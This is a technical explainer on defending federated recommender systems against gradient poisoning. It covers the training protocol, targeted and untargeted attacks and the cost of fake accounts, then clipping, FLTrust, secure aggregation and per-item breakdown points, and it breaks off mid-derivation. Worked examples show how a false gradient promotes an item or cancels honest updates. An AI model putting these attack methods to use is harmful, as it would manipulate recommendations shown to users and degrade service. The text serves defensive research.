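# Server-side defences against gradient poisoning in federated recommender systems

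## Federated recommendation, gradient poisoning and what is asked of the server

A recommender system predicts which films, songs or products a person will like from their past choices and other people's. Most systems collect everyone's history on a central server, but a federated recommender leaves each person's history on their own device. The devices, called clients, train a shared model together and send the server only gradients, which are lists of numbers that specify how the model should change.

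This protects privacy, but it also lets every participant directly influence the model. Anyone who controls a few clients can send false gradients to push an item into other people's recommendations or to make recommendations worse for everybody. The data never leave the device, so the server cannot compare a gradient with the data behind it, and a server-side defence has to work with the gradients themselves.

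### Scores from embeddings

*A Scenario-Oriented Survey of Federated Recommender Systems* (Mi, Shen and colleagues, 2025) divides a recommendation model into a user embedding, an item embedding and an interaction function. An embedding is a vector, a short list of numbers, that represents one user or item. The interaction function computes a score from a user vector and an item vector.

Matrix factorisation is the most common model in federated recommendation, according to *A Survey on Federated Recommendation Systems* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2023). It scores an item for a user by taking the dot product of their vectors, which means multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding the results. For a user at (1, 0.5), a film at (0.8, 0.4) scores 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.0 and a film at (0.2, −0.6) scores 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, so the first film ranks higher. The system scores every item the user has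 not yet interacted with and recommends the K highest.

Other models learn the interaction function as well. Neural collaborative filtering (NCF) concatenates the user and item embeddings and passes them through a neural network. In *Manipulating Federated Recommender Systems*, Yuan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) use embeddings of 32 numbers and three layers of 64, 32 and 16 units. Their second model, LightGCN, refines the embeddings using a graph that links users to the items they have chosen. In the federated version, each client sees only its own part of that graph. In all these models, each item has one embedding that is used to compute its score for every user, so anyone who changes that embedding changes the item's scores for all users at once.

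### One round of training

**V** is the table of item embeddings, with one row per item, and Θ is any other shared weights, such as neural network layers. Yuan and colleagues follow a framework that Ammad-ud-din and colleagues published in 2019, as do most later systems. The server first initialises **V** and Θ, and each client initialises its own user embedding. Round *t* then runs as follows.

1. The server picks a random subset of the clients.
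2. It sends them the current shared parameters, **V**(t−1) and Θ(t−1).
3. Each selected client adds its private user embedding, which gives it a complete recommender, and trains on its local data. It updates the user embedding and keeps it on the device.
4. Each client uploads its gradients for **V** and Θ.
5. The server adds up the gradients and takes one step against the total, scaled by the learning rate *lr*:

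$$V_t = V_{t-1} - lr \sum_{i} \nabla V_{t-1}^{(i)}$$

Here *i* runs over the selected clients, and Θ changes by the same formula.

A client's local data consist of the items its user has interacted with, labelled 1, and a sample of other items, labelled 0. Yuan and colleagues sample four other items for each item the user has interacted with. The client's loss is the binary cross-entropy, which grows as the predicted probability of an interaction moves away from the label. A client has no real gradient for items outside its local data, so only some clients update any given item, which is called sparse aggregation.

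Papers differ on step 5. *Preventing the Popular Item Embedding Based Attack in Federated Recommendations* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) also uses a plain sum when no defence is running, while *PipAttack* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2021) divides the sum by the number of selected clients. If that number is the same in every round, the difference is equivalent to a change in the learning rate.

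### How one false gradient moves an item

This example has two items, A and B, and three clients, with two-number embeddings and a learning rate of 1 to simplify the arithmetic. Clients 1 and 2 are honest. Their user embeddings are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and both users have interacted with A but not with B. After earlier training rounds, A's embedding is (1.1, 1.1) and B's is (−1.1, −1.1), so each of these users has a score of 1.1 for A and −1.1 for B. The logistic function converts these scores to probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25.

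Under the cross-entropy loss, a client's gradient for an item equals (predicted probability − label) × user embedding. Client 1 therefore sends (0.75 − 1) × (1, 0) = (−0.25, 0) for A and (0.25 − 0) × (1, 0) = (0.25, 0) for B. Client 2 computes and sends its gradients the same way, along its own axis. Client 3 belongs to an attacker who wants to promote B, and it sends numbers that aren't computed from any data.

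| Item | Before | Client 1 | Client 2 | Client 3 (false) | Sum | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1.1, 1.1) | (−0.25, 0) | (0, −0.25) | (0, 0) | (−0.25, −0.25) | (1.35, 1.35) |
| B | (−1.1, −1.1) | (0.25, 0) | (0, 0.25) | (−3, −3) | (−2.75, −2.75) | (1.65, 1.65) |

Item B now scores 1.65 for both honest users, compared with 1.35 for A. It ranks first on both lists, even though both honest clients sent gradients that would lower its score.

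The attacker's advantage is that the protocol does not limit the size of the gradient client 3 uploads. In this model, an honest gradient for one item is never longer than the user's embedding, because the probability minus the label lies between −1 and 1. Averaging would not remove this advantage, since a false gradient of (−8, −8) would still put B on top if the server divided the sum by three.

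Honest training counteracts the poisoning. If client 3 sends no update in the next round, clients 1 and 2 both predict an interaction with B at probability 0.84, but the label is 0, so their updates lower B's score to about 0.81, while A's rises to 1.56. However, only clients that have B in their local data contribute to this correction, so an item that few honest clients hold is corrected very little.

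### Kinds of attack

Client 3 used gradient poisoning, also called model poisoning. In data poisoning, the older method, the attacker invents interactions and lets training run normally on them. Suppose client 3 had instead used data poisoning, with a user embedding of (0.7, 0.7) and a false claim to have chosen B. Its gradient would be about (−0.58, −0.58), and B would rise from −1.1 to about −0.8, still far below A.

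Data poisoning has a second disadvantage in federated systems. Zhang and colleagues point out in the PipAttack paper that attackers of centralised systems design their fake interactions with knowledge of the whole dataset, which no federated client has. In experiments by Yuan and colleagues, a simple data-poisoning attack with 0.1% malicious clients achieved nothing. Their own gradient attack, PSMU, used the same share of malicious clients and put the chosen items in front of all users within three epochs of global training.

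Attacks also differ in aim. A targeted attack tries to get chosen items recommended to more users, usually for money. Demoting an item works similarly, but most papers study promotion. The attacker also has a reason to leave other recommendations intact, since a visible loss of quality would reveal the attack. *Spattack* (Yan, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) promotes items only to a chosen group, such as health supplements to older people, and leaves other users' lists largely unchanged.

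An untargeted attack is meant to make recommendations worse for everyone. Sun and colleagues name competing companies as the likely attackers. *Rethinking Byzantine Robustness in Federated Recommendation from Sparse Aggregation Perspective* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) formally defines the attack as choosing gradients that raise the honest users' total loss as much as possible after the server's update. The attack in this paper and the one by Yan and colleagues are both named Spattack, so they are called below the sparse-aggregation attack and the subgroup attack, respectively.

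### What the attacker knows and what accounts cost

Recent work on targeted attacks generally assumes an attacker with limited knowledge and access. Yan and colleagues let it see the shared parameters at each step and fully control its own clients' models and gradients. In their work on popular item embeddings, Zhang and colleagues also give it the learning rate and model structure, but let it see the shared parameters only in rounds when the server selects one of its clients. Any participant needs this much to train. The attacker cannot see honest users' embeddings, histories or gradients, and it cannot write to the shared model directly.

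Earlier papers assumed that the attacker knows more. The PipAttack adversary knows how popular each item is, and FedRecAttack needs part of the honest users' interactions. The strongest versions of the sparse-aggregation attack assume the attacker knows every honest user's gradient. Zhang and colleagues include them as a worst case, alongside versions that upload only random noise. A defence that works against a less-informed attacker may therefore fail against a better-informed one, and results under different assumptions about what the attacker knows are not directly comparable.

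An attacker can obtain clients by taking over real users' devices or by registering new accounts. Yin, Xu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Poisoning Federated Recommender Systems with Fake Users* that registering accounts takes far fewer resources. To take over a device, the attacker must break in and stay hidden, or pay the owner, whereas an attacker can simulate many fake users on a single machine. On data from the review site Yelp, their attack got an item recommended to more than 70% of genuine users when 0.05% of users were fake.

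The low price of fake accounts supports the argument. According to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, the text-message verification needed to open an account cost an average of $0.26 in the United States and $0.10 in the United Kingdom over the year to July 2025. The worldwide average for Amazon was $0.12. On a dataset of 6,040 users, the 0.1% of malicious clients in Yuan and colleagues' experiments is six accounts. Verifying them would cost $1.56 at the US price. For a service with ten million users, 0.1% would be 10,000 accounts, and verifying them would cost $2,600.

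These sums don't include the cost of the software that makes an account behave as a training client. Some purchases also fail. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, phone numbers from one large vendor worked 21% of the time, and those from another worked more than 90% of the time. Even so, the price of accounts alone is unlikely to deter anyone who stands to profit from the promotion.

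### Measuring attacks and accuracy

The success of a targeted attack is measured by the exposure ratio at rank K, or ER@K. For a set *T* of target items,

$$ER@K = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{j \in T}\frac{\text{users who have not interacted with } j \text{ and find it in their top } K}{\text{users who have not interacted with } j}$$

Suppose there are ten honest users and one target item, which two of them already know. If two of the other eight get it in their top five recommendations, ER@5 is 2/8 = 0.25. A value of 1.0 means that the item reaches every user who doesn't already know it. Yuan and colleagues choose the least popular items as targets, so that almost any exposure results from the attack. Yin and colleagues call the same quantity HR@K, which has a different meaning elsewhere.

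HR@K, the hit ratio, usually measures accuracy. The experimenter hides one of each user's interactions, trains on the rest, and counts how often the hidden item appears in that user's top K. NDCG@K (normalised discounted cumulative gain) also accounts for the hidden item's rank. With one hidden item per user, an item at rank *r* earns 1/log₂(*r* + 1) if *r* is at most K and nothing otherwise, and NDCG@K is the average over users.

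If four users' hidden items land at ranks 1, 3, 7 and 20, three of the four are in the top ten, so HR@10 is 0.75. The NDCG@10 contributions are 1, 0.5, 0.33 and 0, which average 0.46. If the item at rank 7 moved to rank 1, HR@10 would stay at 0.75 but NDCG@10 would rise to 0.63.

These scores depend on how the experimenter ranks the hidden item. In the sparse-aggregation study, Zhang and colleagues hide each user's latest interaction and rank it among 100 random items the user has not touched, because ranking the full catalogue takes too long. A random ordering would give an HR@10 of about 0.10. Their undefended model reached 0.463 on the film dataset MovieLens-1M. With 3% malicious clients, a data-poisoning attack that flips labels did not change this score, while the strongest version of the sparse-aggregation attack cut it to 0.168, not far above chance. Yuan and colleagues report HR@20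 with a fifth of the data held out for testing, so their accuracy figures are not comparable with these.

### The datasets

Most of the evidence on defences comes from MovieLens-1M, a set of film ratings that GroupLens released in February 2003. Its documentation, which IEEE DataPort's *MovieLens 1m* reproduces, describes 1,000,209 ratings by 6,040 people who joined the MovieLens site in 2000. The recommender papers report 3,706 films in it. Researchers treat each person as a client and usually record only that the person rated a film, so a low rating counts the same as a high one.

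| Dataset | Users | Items | Interactions | Average per user | Average per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-100K | 943 | 1,682 | 100,000 | 106 | 59 |
| MovieLens-1M | 6,040 | 3,706 | 1,000,209 | 166 | 270 |
| Steam (video games) | 3,753 | 5,134 | 114,713 | 31 | 22 |
| Amazon Digital Music | 16,566 | 11,797 | 169,781 | 10 | 14 |

MovieLens-1M is unusually dense. Its average film has 270 interactions, while the average product in Amazon Digital Music has 14, so an attacker on the Amazon data faces far fewer honest gradients per item. MovieLens-1M is therefore the easier test for a defence. All four datasets are also small compared with the systems they represent, which can have millions of clients, according to Mi and colleagues.

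### The three requirements

Yuan and colleagues say a server-side defence should "seamlessly integrate into the basic FedRec protocol", eliminate the influence of poisoning attacks, and have "negligible side effects".

The first requirement fixes where the defence sits. In their algorithm it is a single step after the clients' uploads and before the update, so the server replaces the plain sum with some other function *D* of the gradients:

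$$V_t = V_{t-1} - lr \cdot D\left(\nabla V_{t-1}^{(1)}, \ldots, \nabla V_{t-1}^{(n)}\right)$$

The function may use information the server has stored from earlier rounds, as the defence HiCS does, but honest clients behave exactly as before. The formula requires the server to read each client's gradient, which it cannot do under secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the sum of the gradients.

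A defence eliminates the influence of a targeted attack if exposure returns to normal, meaning that ER@K with both attack and defence matches ER@K with neither. For an untargeted attack, the test is whether HR@K and NDCG@K return to the values of a clean model.

A defence's side effects are its effects on honest users' recommendations. The cleanest measure is the accuracy loss, in HR@K or NDCG@K, from switching the defence on when nobody is attacking. Yuan and colleagues do not define "negligible" numerically, and in their summary they mark each defence only with a tick or a cross. They also compared accuracy in runs that included their own attack, which makes the measure slightly less clean, although the attack alone barely changed accuracy with 0.1% malicious clients.

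Each of these requirements is easy to meet alone, but meeting them together is difficult because *D* must separate poisoned gradients from honest ones well enough using only their values. A server that discarded every gradient would defeat every attack, but its model would learn nothing. Accepting every gradient would not harm honest users by excluding their updates, but it would not stop any attackers.

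It also has to do so from the first round, because the server cannot know when an attack will begin. In the PipAttack setting the malicious clients train normally until the chosen moment, so a clean record is no evidence of honesty. Waiting for symptoms is risky too, given that PSMU needed at most three epochs to reach every user. And the damage does not vanish when the false gradients stop. Unrolling the update formula from the start of training to its end at round *T*, with *s* the round in which the attack begins, gives

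$$V_T = V_0 - lr\left(\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \nabla V_t + \sum_{t=s}^{T-1} \nabla \tilde{V}_t\right)$$

where the second sum holds the false gradients. A defence that starts later than *s* leaves the earlier false terms in the total, and only further honest training can work against them.

Yuan and colleagues therefore turn on each defence at the start of training, although their attacks begin only in the eighth epoch. In a real deployment, an attack might never come, but honest users would still experience any loss of accuracy the defence causes.

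## What it means for a defence to fit the existing protocol

Many published defences need more than the single server-side step that the basic protocol leaves room for. Some need data the server does not have, and others need new software on every device. Seven questions show how far a defence departs from the protocol:

1. Does the server read only what clients already upload, which is their gradients for **V** and Θ?
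2. Do honest clients train exactly as before?
3. Does each round keep the same messages, with nothing extra to send or wait for?
4. Can the server run the defence without clean reference data?
5. Does the defence work when every round brings a different random sample of clients?
6. Does it work for matrix factorisation, neural and graph recommenders alike?
7. Can the server afford the memory and computing time?

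The operator can deploy a defence that meets every requirement by changing the software on one server. If clients have to train differently or send more data, the operator must update the app on every device, and the attacker's clients can ignore the update.

Restricting a defence to the uploaded gradients rules out some methods used in other kinds of federated learning. Yuan and colleagues point out that a method that needs access to the whole model cannot work here, because the user embeddings stay on the devices. A server that trains an image classifier can test each new version on a few held-out pictures, but a recommender's server cannot do the same because its item table produces no scores without a user embedding.

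### Sampling, model types and server costs

Random sampling makes it hard for a defence to judge clients by their past behaviour. If a service has a million clients and selects 1,000 per round, each client takes part once every 1,000 rounds on average, so the server has almost no history for most of them. An attacker can also replace an account that has a bad record with a new one for a few cents. Records about items don't have this problem. HiCS, for example, keeps a running total with one row per item, and it makes no difference which clients contributed to the row.

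All three model types upload a gradient for **V**, so a defence that operates on item rows can run on any of them, though it may not work equally well on each. With 0.1% malicious clients, simple clipping held the PSMU attack to an exposure ratio of 0.1 or less on the neural model Fed-NCF, but on the graph model Fed-LightGCN the attack still reached every user. Neural models also have the shared weights Θ, which HiCS does not defend. Yuan and colleagues argue that the many honest clients outweigh false gradients for Θ.

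The memory a defence needs depends mostly on whether the server can process uploads one at a time. The item table for MovieLens-1M has 3,706 rows of 32 numbers, or 0.47 MB at four bytes per number. A sum needs only one running total of that size, but a median needs every client's values at once. That takes 474 MB for 1,000 full tables, although the server can avoid most of this by storing only the non-zero rows. Computing time can also grow faster than the number of clients. Krum, a rule that selects the gradient closest to its neighbours, compares every pair of clients' gradients, which means 499,500 comparisons for 1,000 clients.

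### A clean dataset at the server

Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, give the server a small dataset of its own that it knows to be free of poisoning, called the root dataset. About 100 examples are enough in their experiments. In each round the server trains on this dataset and obtains its own update **g**₀. It then processes the clients' updates in three steps:

1. It computes the cosine similarity *c* between each client's update **g**ᵢ and **g**₀, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. The client's trust score *TS* is *c* if *c* is positive and 0 otherwise.
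2. It rescales each client's update to the length of **g**₀.
3. It averages the rescaled updates, weighted by trust score.

$$\mathbf{g} = \frac{1}{\sum_j TS_j}\sum_i TS_i \cdot \frac{\lVert \mathbf{g}_0 \rVert}{\lVert \mathbf{g}_i \rVert}\,\mathbf{g}_i$$

Clients train as before and send nothing new, and the method tolerates a large share of attackers. On one version of the handwritten-digit dataset MNIST, the error rate stayed at 0.04 when 60% of clients were malicious and had tailored their attack to the defence. Undefended training without an attack had the same error rate. The other datasets also contained images, except for one of human activity recorded by smartphones.

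A root dataset is hard to obtain for a recommender. Cao and colleagues suggest paying people to label digits, and mention that Google has its employees type on its Gboard keyboard. A hired worker can label a digit because there is a right answer, but cannot say which films a stranger would have chosen. The server would need real interactions from staff, paid volunteers or users who agree to share their histories, and it would then judge everyone else's updates by those people's tastes.

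In the example with items A and B, suppose the root dataset comes from one employee who, like client 1, has the user embedding (1, 0) and has chosen A but not B. The server's gradient is then the same as client 1's, so client 1 gets a trust score of 1. The attacker, client 3, has a cosine of −0.5 with the server's gradient and gets a score of 0. But honest client 2, whose user embedding is (0, 1), has a cosine of 0 and also gets a score of 0. FLTrust therefore stops the attack but also discards half of the honest training signal.

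Sparse aggregation makes this worse. In matrix factorisation, a client whose items do not overlap with the root dataset always has a cosine of 0. In Amazon Digital Music, the average client has about 51 of the 11,797 items, counting four sampled items for each real interaction. If all items were equally popular, about two in three clients would share no item with a root dataset of 100. Popular items would raise the overlap, and a neural model's shared weights would give the server something to compare for every client. Still, the mathematical guarantee for FLTrust assumes that the root data and every client's data come from the same distribution, but a recommender is meant to learn how users differ.

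Another organisation can hold the clean data instead of the server. *FL-OA* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) argues that privacy rules make it hard for a server to build a root dataset, so its server forwards all client updates to an outside auditor, which returns a score for each. The auditor also needs the current model every round, which brings the number of added transfers between companies to three. Clients must also train differently, with an extra gradient step and a correction term that bring honest updates closer together. The design therefore meets the requirement on clean data but not those on messages and client training, and it exposes every user's gradients to a second company.

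### Devices that hide their gradients

The gradients are sensitive because they reveal what people have chosen. *SecEmb* (Mai, Ding and colleagues, 2025) notes that the positions of the non-zero rows show which items a user has rated. The sampled items in the standard protocol obscure this a little, since only one non-zero row in five belongs to a real choice. In matrix factorisation, however, the label determines the sign of each row, so the rows for chosen items point one way and the rows for sampled items point the opposite way, as client 1's rows for A and B did. A curious server can therefore sort the rows by direction and recover the user's history.

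A device can protect itself by adding random noise to its gradients, but it has to add noise to every row to hide which ones are empty. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 on each of the 118,592 numbers in the MovieLens-1M table has a total length of about 3.4. Yuan and colleagues clip each client's upload to a length of 1, so the server would shrink an honest noisy upload, including its true signal, to less than a third of its size. Raising the limit to accommodate the noise would also let attackers send larger uploads.

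Devices can also send made-up gradients for decoy items, which the user has never touched. If 1,000 clients each add 50 random decoys on MovieLens-1M, every film receives 13 or 14 fake gradients per round on average. For a film that only three honest clients hold, most of the gradients the server compares are then fake, so an attacker's may not stand out. A defence that works on plain gradients may therefore fail once devices add this kind of privacy protection, even though the message format is the same.

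### What the optimiser does afterwards

Many systems replace the plain update formula with an optimiser that rescales the gradient first. Yuan and colleagues train with Adam, a common choice, but don't specify whether the server or the clients run it. Adam keeps a running average of each parameter's gradient and another of its square, and divides the first by the square root of the second. In the first round this ratio is 1 or −1 whatever the gradient's size, so the parameter moves by the full learning rate.

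This can cancel the effect of clipping. In the example, the sum for item B was (−2.75, −2.75). If the server clips client 3's upload to a length of 0.5, the sum becomes about (−0.10, −0.10). With the plain formula, B then rises by 0.10 instead of 2.75, but in a first round with Adam, B rises by the same amount with or without this clipping. Clipping to 0.3 helps because the honest gradients then outweigh the false one and the sum changes sign. If no honest client holds an item that round, no clipping limit above zero changes the sign of its sum.

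Adam also keeps moving a parameter after its gradients stop. If the server applies Adam to the whole table every round with the usual settings, a row that receives its only gradient in round 100 moves by about ten times the learning rate in total. Results for a defence under the plain formula therefore do not carry over to a server that uses Adam.

### Secure aggregation

Secure aggregation prevents the server from seeing individual gradients. In the best-known version, every pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. One client adds it to its gradient and the other subtracts it. The table shows this for the first number in item B's gradient, with masks of 7 for clients 1 and 2, −4 for clients 1 and 3, and 2 for clients 2 and 3.

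| Client | True gradient | Masks | What the server receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (honest) | 0.25 | +7 − 4 | 3.25 |
| 2 (honest) | 0 | −7 + 2 | −5 |
| 3 (attacker) | −3 | +4 − 2 | −1 |
| Sum | −2.75 | 0 | −2.75 |

Each mask is added once and subtracted once, so the sum is correct. The server learns nothing from the separate uploads. The attacker's masked value is the smallest of the three in size, although its true gradient is by far the largest. Real protocols use whole numbers that wrap around at a fixed limit, which makes every masked value equally likely.

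The server cannot clip these uploads either. If it limited each one to between −1 and 1, it would get 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, which has no relation to the gradients. It also cannot leave out client 3, because the other two uploads add up to −1.75, which is their honest total of 0.25 plus two masks that no longer cancel. Masks also fail to cancel when a phone loses its connection, so practical protocols let the remaining clients reconstruct the missing masks. Herath, Rahulamathavan and colleagues (2025) note in *DSFL* that the work of agreeing on masks grows with the square of the number of clients. Later protocols reduce this growth considerably.

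Medians, Krum and FLTrust need each client's separate gradients, so secure aggregation rules them out in their ordinary form. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning*, a survey by P V, Gupta and colleagues (2026), lists inspecting client updates as possible only without secure aggregation. In principle, the server could use general-purpose cryptography to compute a median on hidden values, but Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021), in *RoFL*, consider the overhead prohibitive. The server can still limit the sum itself, for instance by capping how far an item may move in one round. The later stages of HiCS do this and need only sums, but its first stage clips each client's gradients.

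### Proofs that a gradient is small

Lycklama and colleagues restore the server's ability to limit the size of each client's update under secure aggregation. Honest clients clip their own updates to the limit. Each client then sends its masked update with commitments, which are sealed values that the server can add up without opening, and a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the sealed values are within the limit without revealing them. The protocol still uses only one server, but clients need new software and have more to compute and send.

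In tests on digit recognition, with 30 of 3,383 clients selected per round, a single client could make the model misread chosen digits by multiplying its update by 30. A limit of 4.0 on the update's length stopped this. Limits were much less effective when the attacker targeted rare kinds of input, such as sevens written in the European style. The closest equivalent in a recommender is an unpopular item, which is what most attackers want to promote.

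The proofs take longer to create and check when the item table is large. According to *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2024), this time grows in proportion to the number of parameters in RoFL, although the size of the proofs grows much more slowly. Mai and colleagues use a set of Yelp reviews with 93,386 items, so a table with 64 parameters per item has about six million parameters. A client with 300 items in its local data has non-zero gradients for only 0.3% of the items. Its proof must still cover the whole table, because leaving out the empty rows would reveal which items it holds.

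The limit also applies to the upload as a whole, so an attacker can put the entire length of 1 on a single item, while an honest client that spreads it evenly over 300 items gives each row 0.058. A separate limit for each row would reduce this advantage, but the client would then have to prove 93,386 limits instead of one. EIFFeL, a 2022 system that *ByzSFL* (2025) cites, also aims to guarantee the integrity of updates in federated learning. In any such system, clients must either prove facts about empty rows or reveal that they are empty.

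### Sums over small groups

A less demanding compromise is to divide the clients into groups, run secure aggregation within each group and compare the group sums. The server can then discard a suspicious group, along with the honest clients in it. The table shows the effect of group size when groups are formed at random. The last column uses the average client in Amazon Digital Music and assumes that all items are equally popular.

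| Clients per group | Groups with an attacker, 1% malicious | Groups with an attacker, 10% malicious | Non-zero rows that come from one client |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 41% | 98% |
| 10 | 10% | 65% | 96% |
| 50 | 39% | 99% | 81% |

Large groups protect privacy better, but a few attackers can contaminate most of them. Small groups keep more of the honest data but hide very little. In a group of ten, 96% of the non-zero rows are a single client's gradient, because nobody else in the group holds the item. With matrix factorisation, the server could also match rows that lie along the same line to recover one member's whole list of items, though not which member it belongs to. On MovieLens-1M, where clients hold many more of the films, the share for groups of ten drops to about 10%. Group sums are therefore a poor fit for sparse catalogues, where individual gradients reveal the most.

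### Two servers

If there are two servers, a client can split its gradient between them. In DSFL, the system by Herath and colleagues, the client draws a large random number, then sends one server the gradient plus that number and the other the gradient minus it. A gradient of −3 with a random number of 12 becomes 9 and −15. Neither value reveals much alone, but their average is −3.

DSFL combines this with group sums to find attackers. The servers form overlapping groups of clients, measure how far each group's average lies from the overall average, and score each client by adding up the distances for its groups. They keep the clients whose scores are closest to the median. The basic experiment had ten clients and seven groups, one of which contained every client. A round took 55.9 milliseconds and 1,088 KB, compared with 22.4 milliseconds and 512 KB for ordinary averaging and 13.2 MB for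 a scheme that computes on encrypted updates.

Those figures come from image classifiers, and several parts of the design are poorly suited to recommenders. The servers need an estimate of how many clients are malicious before they can choose the number of groups. They also keep a credit balance for each client, which works poorly if most clients appear once in a thousand rounds. And in a sparse table, the distance between two group averages depends largely on which items the members hold, so users with unusual tastes could look like attackers.

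Client privacy also depends on the two servers not sharing what they receive, since together they can recover any client's gradient by taking an average. The security theorems for DSFL rely on this assumption, although Herath and colleagues present DSFL as free of it. Lycklama and colleagues chose a single server because independent servers are hard to arrange in practice. A recommender company would have to find a separate organisation that is willing to run half of its training and that users have reason to trust.

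Splitting every number in the table also requires large uploads. On the Yelp data, Mai and colleagues report an upload of 47.81 MB per client per round for ordinary two-server sharing, compared with 0.52 MB for their own protocol, SecEmb. In SecEmb, the client represents each non-zero row as a function that returns the gradient for one item and zero for all others, then splits that function into two short keys, one per server. Neither key alone reveals the item or the gradient. Each server evaluates its keys for every item and adds up the results over all clients, and the two servers' totals together give the true sum. Clients pad or cut their lists to a fixed length to hide the number of items.

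Much of the work moves to the servers. With 1,000 clients and 300 keys each, a server evaluates 28 billion key-item combinations per round on the Yelp data. The upload savings also shrink for models with large neural layers. For one such model on MovieLens-100K, the upload fell only from 14.95 to 14.22 MB.

SecEmb solves the problem of size but does not prevent poisoning, since it hides an attacker's row as well as an honest client's. Defending such a system would require clients to prove that the row inside each key is small without revealing which item it belongs to. RoFL's proofs cover ordinary full-length updates, so they would have to be redesigned to work with these keys.

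How much this conflict matters depends on how real services are set up, and the research offers little evidence about that. Cao and colleagues name three industrial uses of federated learning, none of them a recommender: word prediction in Gboard, credit risk at the Chinese bank WeBank, and drug discovery by a group of pharmaceutical companies. Yuan and colleagues and Mai and colleagues both run their experiments on public datasets but make opposite assumptions about the server. Yuan's group lets it read every gradient, while Mai's group treats its ability to do so as a privacy failure.

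## What it means to remove an attacker's influence when most items get few updates

Removing an attacker's influence can mean three things. In the table, *H* stands for the honest gradients in one round, *F* for the false ones and *D* for the server's rule.

| Meaning | What the defence achieves |
|---|---|
| Bounding | In each round, false gradients change the update by at most a fixed distance *c*: $\lVert D(H \cup F) - D(H) \rVert \le c$ |
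| Excluding | In each round, false gradients do not change the update at all: $D(H \cup F) = D(H)$ |
| Restoring | After training, exposure and accuracy are the same as with neither attack nor defence |

The requirement that Yuan and colleagues set amounts to restoring, but many defences only guarantee bounding.

In the example with items A and B, suppose the server clips every upload to a length of 0.5, and neither honest client has B in its local data. Client 3's clipped gradient then raises B's score by 0.35 for both users in every round. A's score also rises, but by less each round, because the honest clients' predictions for A are approaching the label. B starts 2.2 points behind A and overtakes it in round 11.

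Now suppose both honest clients have B in their local data with a label of 0. Their gradients push B's score down harder as it rises, and it settles at −0.60, where the honest and false gradients cancel out. The server limits the attacker equally in both cases, but B reaches the top only when no honest gradients oppose the false ones.

Experiments also show that bounding an attacker's gradients does not always restore the unattacked result. In their work on popular item embeddings, Zhang and colleagues tested their attack PIECK on MovieLens-100K with 5% malicious clients. With matrix factorisation, limiting gradient length cut the target's ER@10 from 93.4% to 0.1%, compared with 0.2% without an attack. With a neural model, ER@10 stayed at 100% despite the limit.

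Bounding gradients can also fail against an untargeted attacker, who may only need to cancel the honest gradients so that the model never improves on its random starting values. The attacker's gradients need not be larger in total than the honest ones, so a limit loose enough for honest gradients may not stop them.

A defence that excludes every poisoned gradient from the first round onward produces the same model as it would without an attack. This restores the outcome unless the defence itself harms training. In practice, filters exclude gradients that look unusual, and these are not always the poisoned ones. In the PIECK experiments with matrix factorisation, an attack other than PIECK had an ER@10 of 31.1% without a defence and 34.5% when the server discarded the most extreme values. The paper suggests that this rule discarded the few honest gradients for the target item.

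### Sparse aggregation

Under sparse aggregation, the number of honest gradients varies greatly between items. In their study of sparse aggregation, Zhang and colleagues contrast this with dense aggregation, where every client can produce a useful gradient for every shared parameter. Aggregation is usually dense for an image classifier, because every image passes through the same weights.

Aggregation rules that compare whole gradients work poorly when those gradients are sparse. Suppose 50 honest clients take part in a round and three of them have data on a certain film. For one number in the film's embedding, those three send −0.3, −0.2 and −0.1, and the other 47 send 0. The median of the 50 values is 0, so the number doesn't change even though nobody is attacking. A mean keeps the right direction, but it divides the total by 50 instead of 3.

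Zhang and colleagues therefore apply each rule item by item:

$$\mathbf{v}_j^{t} = \mathbf{v}_j^{t-1} - lr \cdot D\left(\left\{\nabla \mathbf{v}_j^{(i)} : i \in S_j\right\}\right)$$

Here **v**ⱼ is the embedding of item *j*, and *S*ⱼ is the set of clients that send a gradient for it. The median of the film's three gradients is −0.2, so the film's embedding is now updated.

Dropping the zeros also makes the median easier to attack. If four malicious clients each send +5, the median of the seven remaining values is +5. If the server had kept the 47 zeros, the median would have been 0. The server cannot check which clients really have the film in their data, so it has to count every client that sends a non-zero row.

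### A separate breakdown point for each item

Suppose a rule has a breakdown point of α, so it tolerates a false fraction of up to α. If an item gets *d* honest gradients and *m* false ones, the rule can fail once

$$\frac{m}{d+m} > \alpha, \quad \text{which is the same as} \quad d < \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,m$$

For a median, α is 0.5, so an item is at risk when it has fewer honest gradients than false ones. On MovieLens-1M, if 1% of clients are malicious, the attacker has 61 accounts. If all of them attack a film with 270 honest gradients, they supply 18% of the total, but for a film with 20 honest gradients they supply 75%. The median breaks down for the first film when 4.3% of all clients are malicious, and for the second when 0.3% are.

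A plain mean has no such protection for any item. The study's first proposition is that a single client can cancel it. Let the honest gradients for an item be **g**₁ to **g**_d, and let the attacker send the negative of their sum. The mean is then

$$\frac{1}{d+1}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{d}\mathbf{g}_i - \sum_{i=1}^{d}\mathbf{g}_i\right) = 0$$

In the earlier example, the honest gradients for A are (−0.25, 0) and (0, −0.25), so an attacker who sends (0.25, 0.25) stops A from moving. If the attacker does this for every item in every round, the model never learns.

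Zhang and colleagues tested this on MovieLens-100K with one attacker and 943 honest clients. HR@10 fell from 0.405 to 0.100, about the same as random ordering. The attacker knew every honest gradient, which a real attacker would not.

The study's second proposition estimates how many items a group of *m* attackers can break when the server uses a more robust rule. It assumes that popularity follows a power law, where the proportion of items with *x* interactions is *Cx*^(−β). A few items are then very popular and most are not. The derivation has three steps:

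1. An item is at risk if its number of interactions is below *x*\* = *m*(1 − α)/α, as above.
2. The share of items with more interactions than *x*\* is the area under the curve to the right of *x*\*:

$$\int_{x^*}^{\infty} Cx^{-\beta}\,dx = \frac{C}{\beta-1}\,(x^*)^{1-\beta}$$

3. All other items are at risk, so their share is

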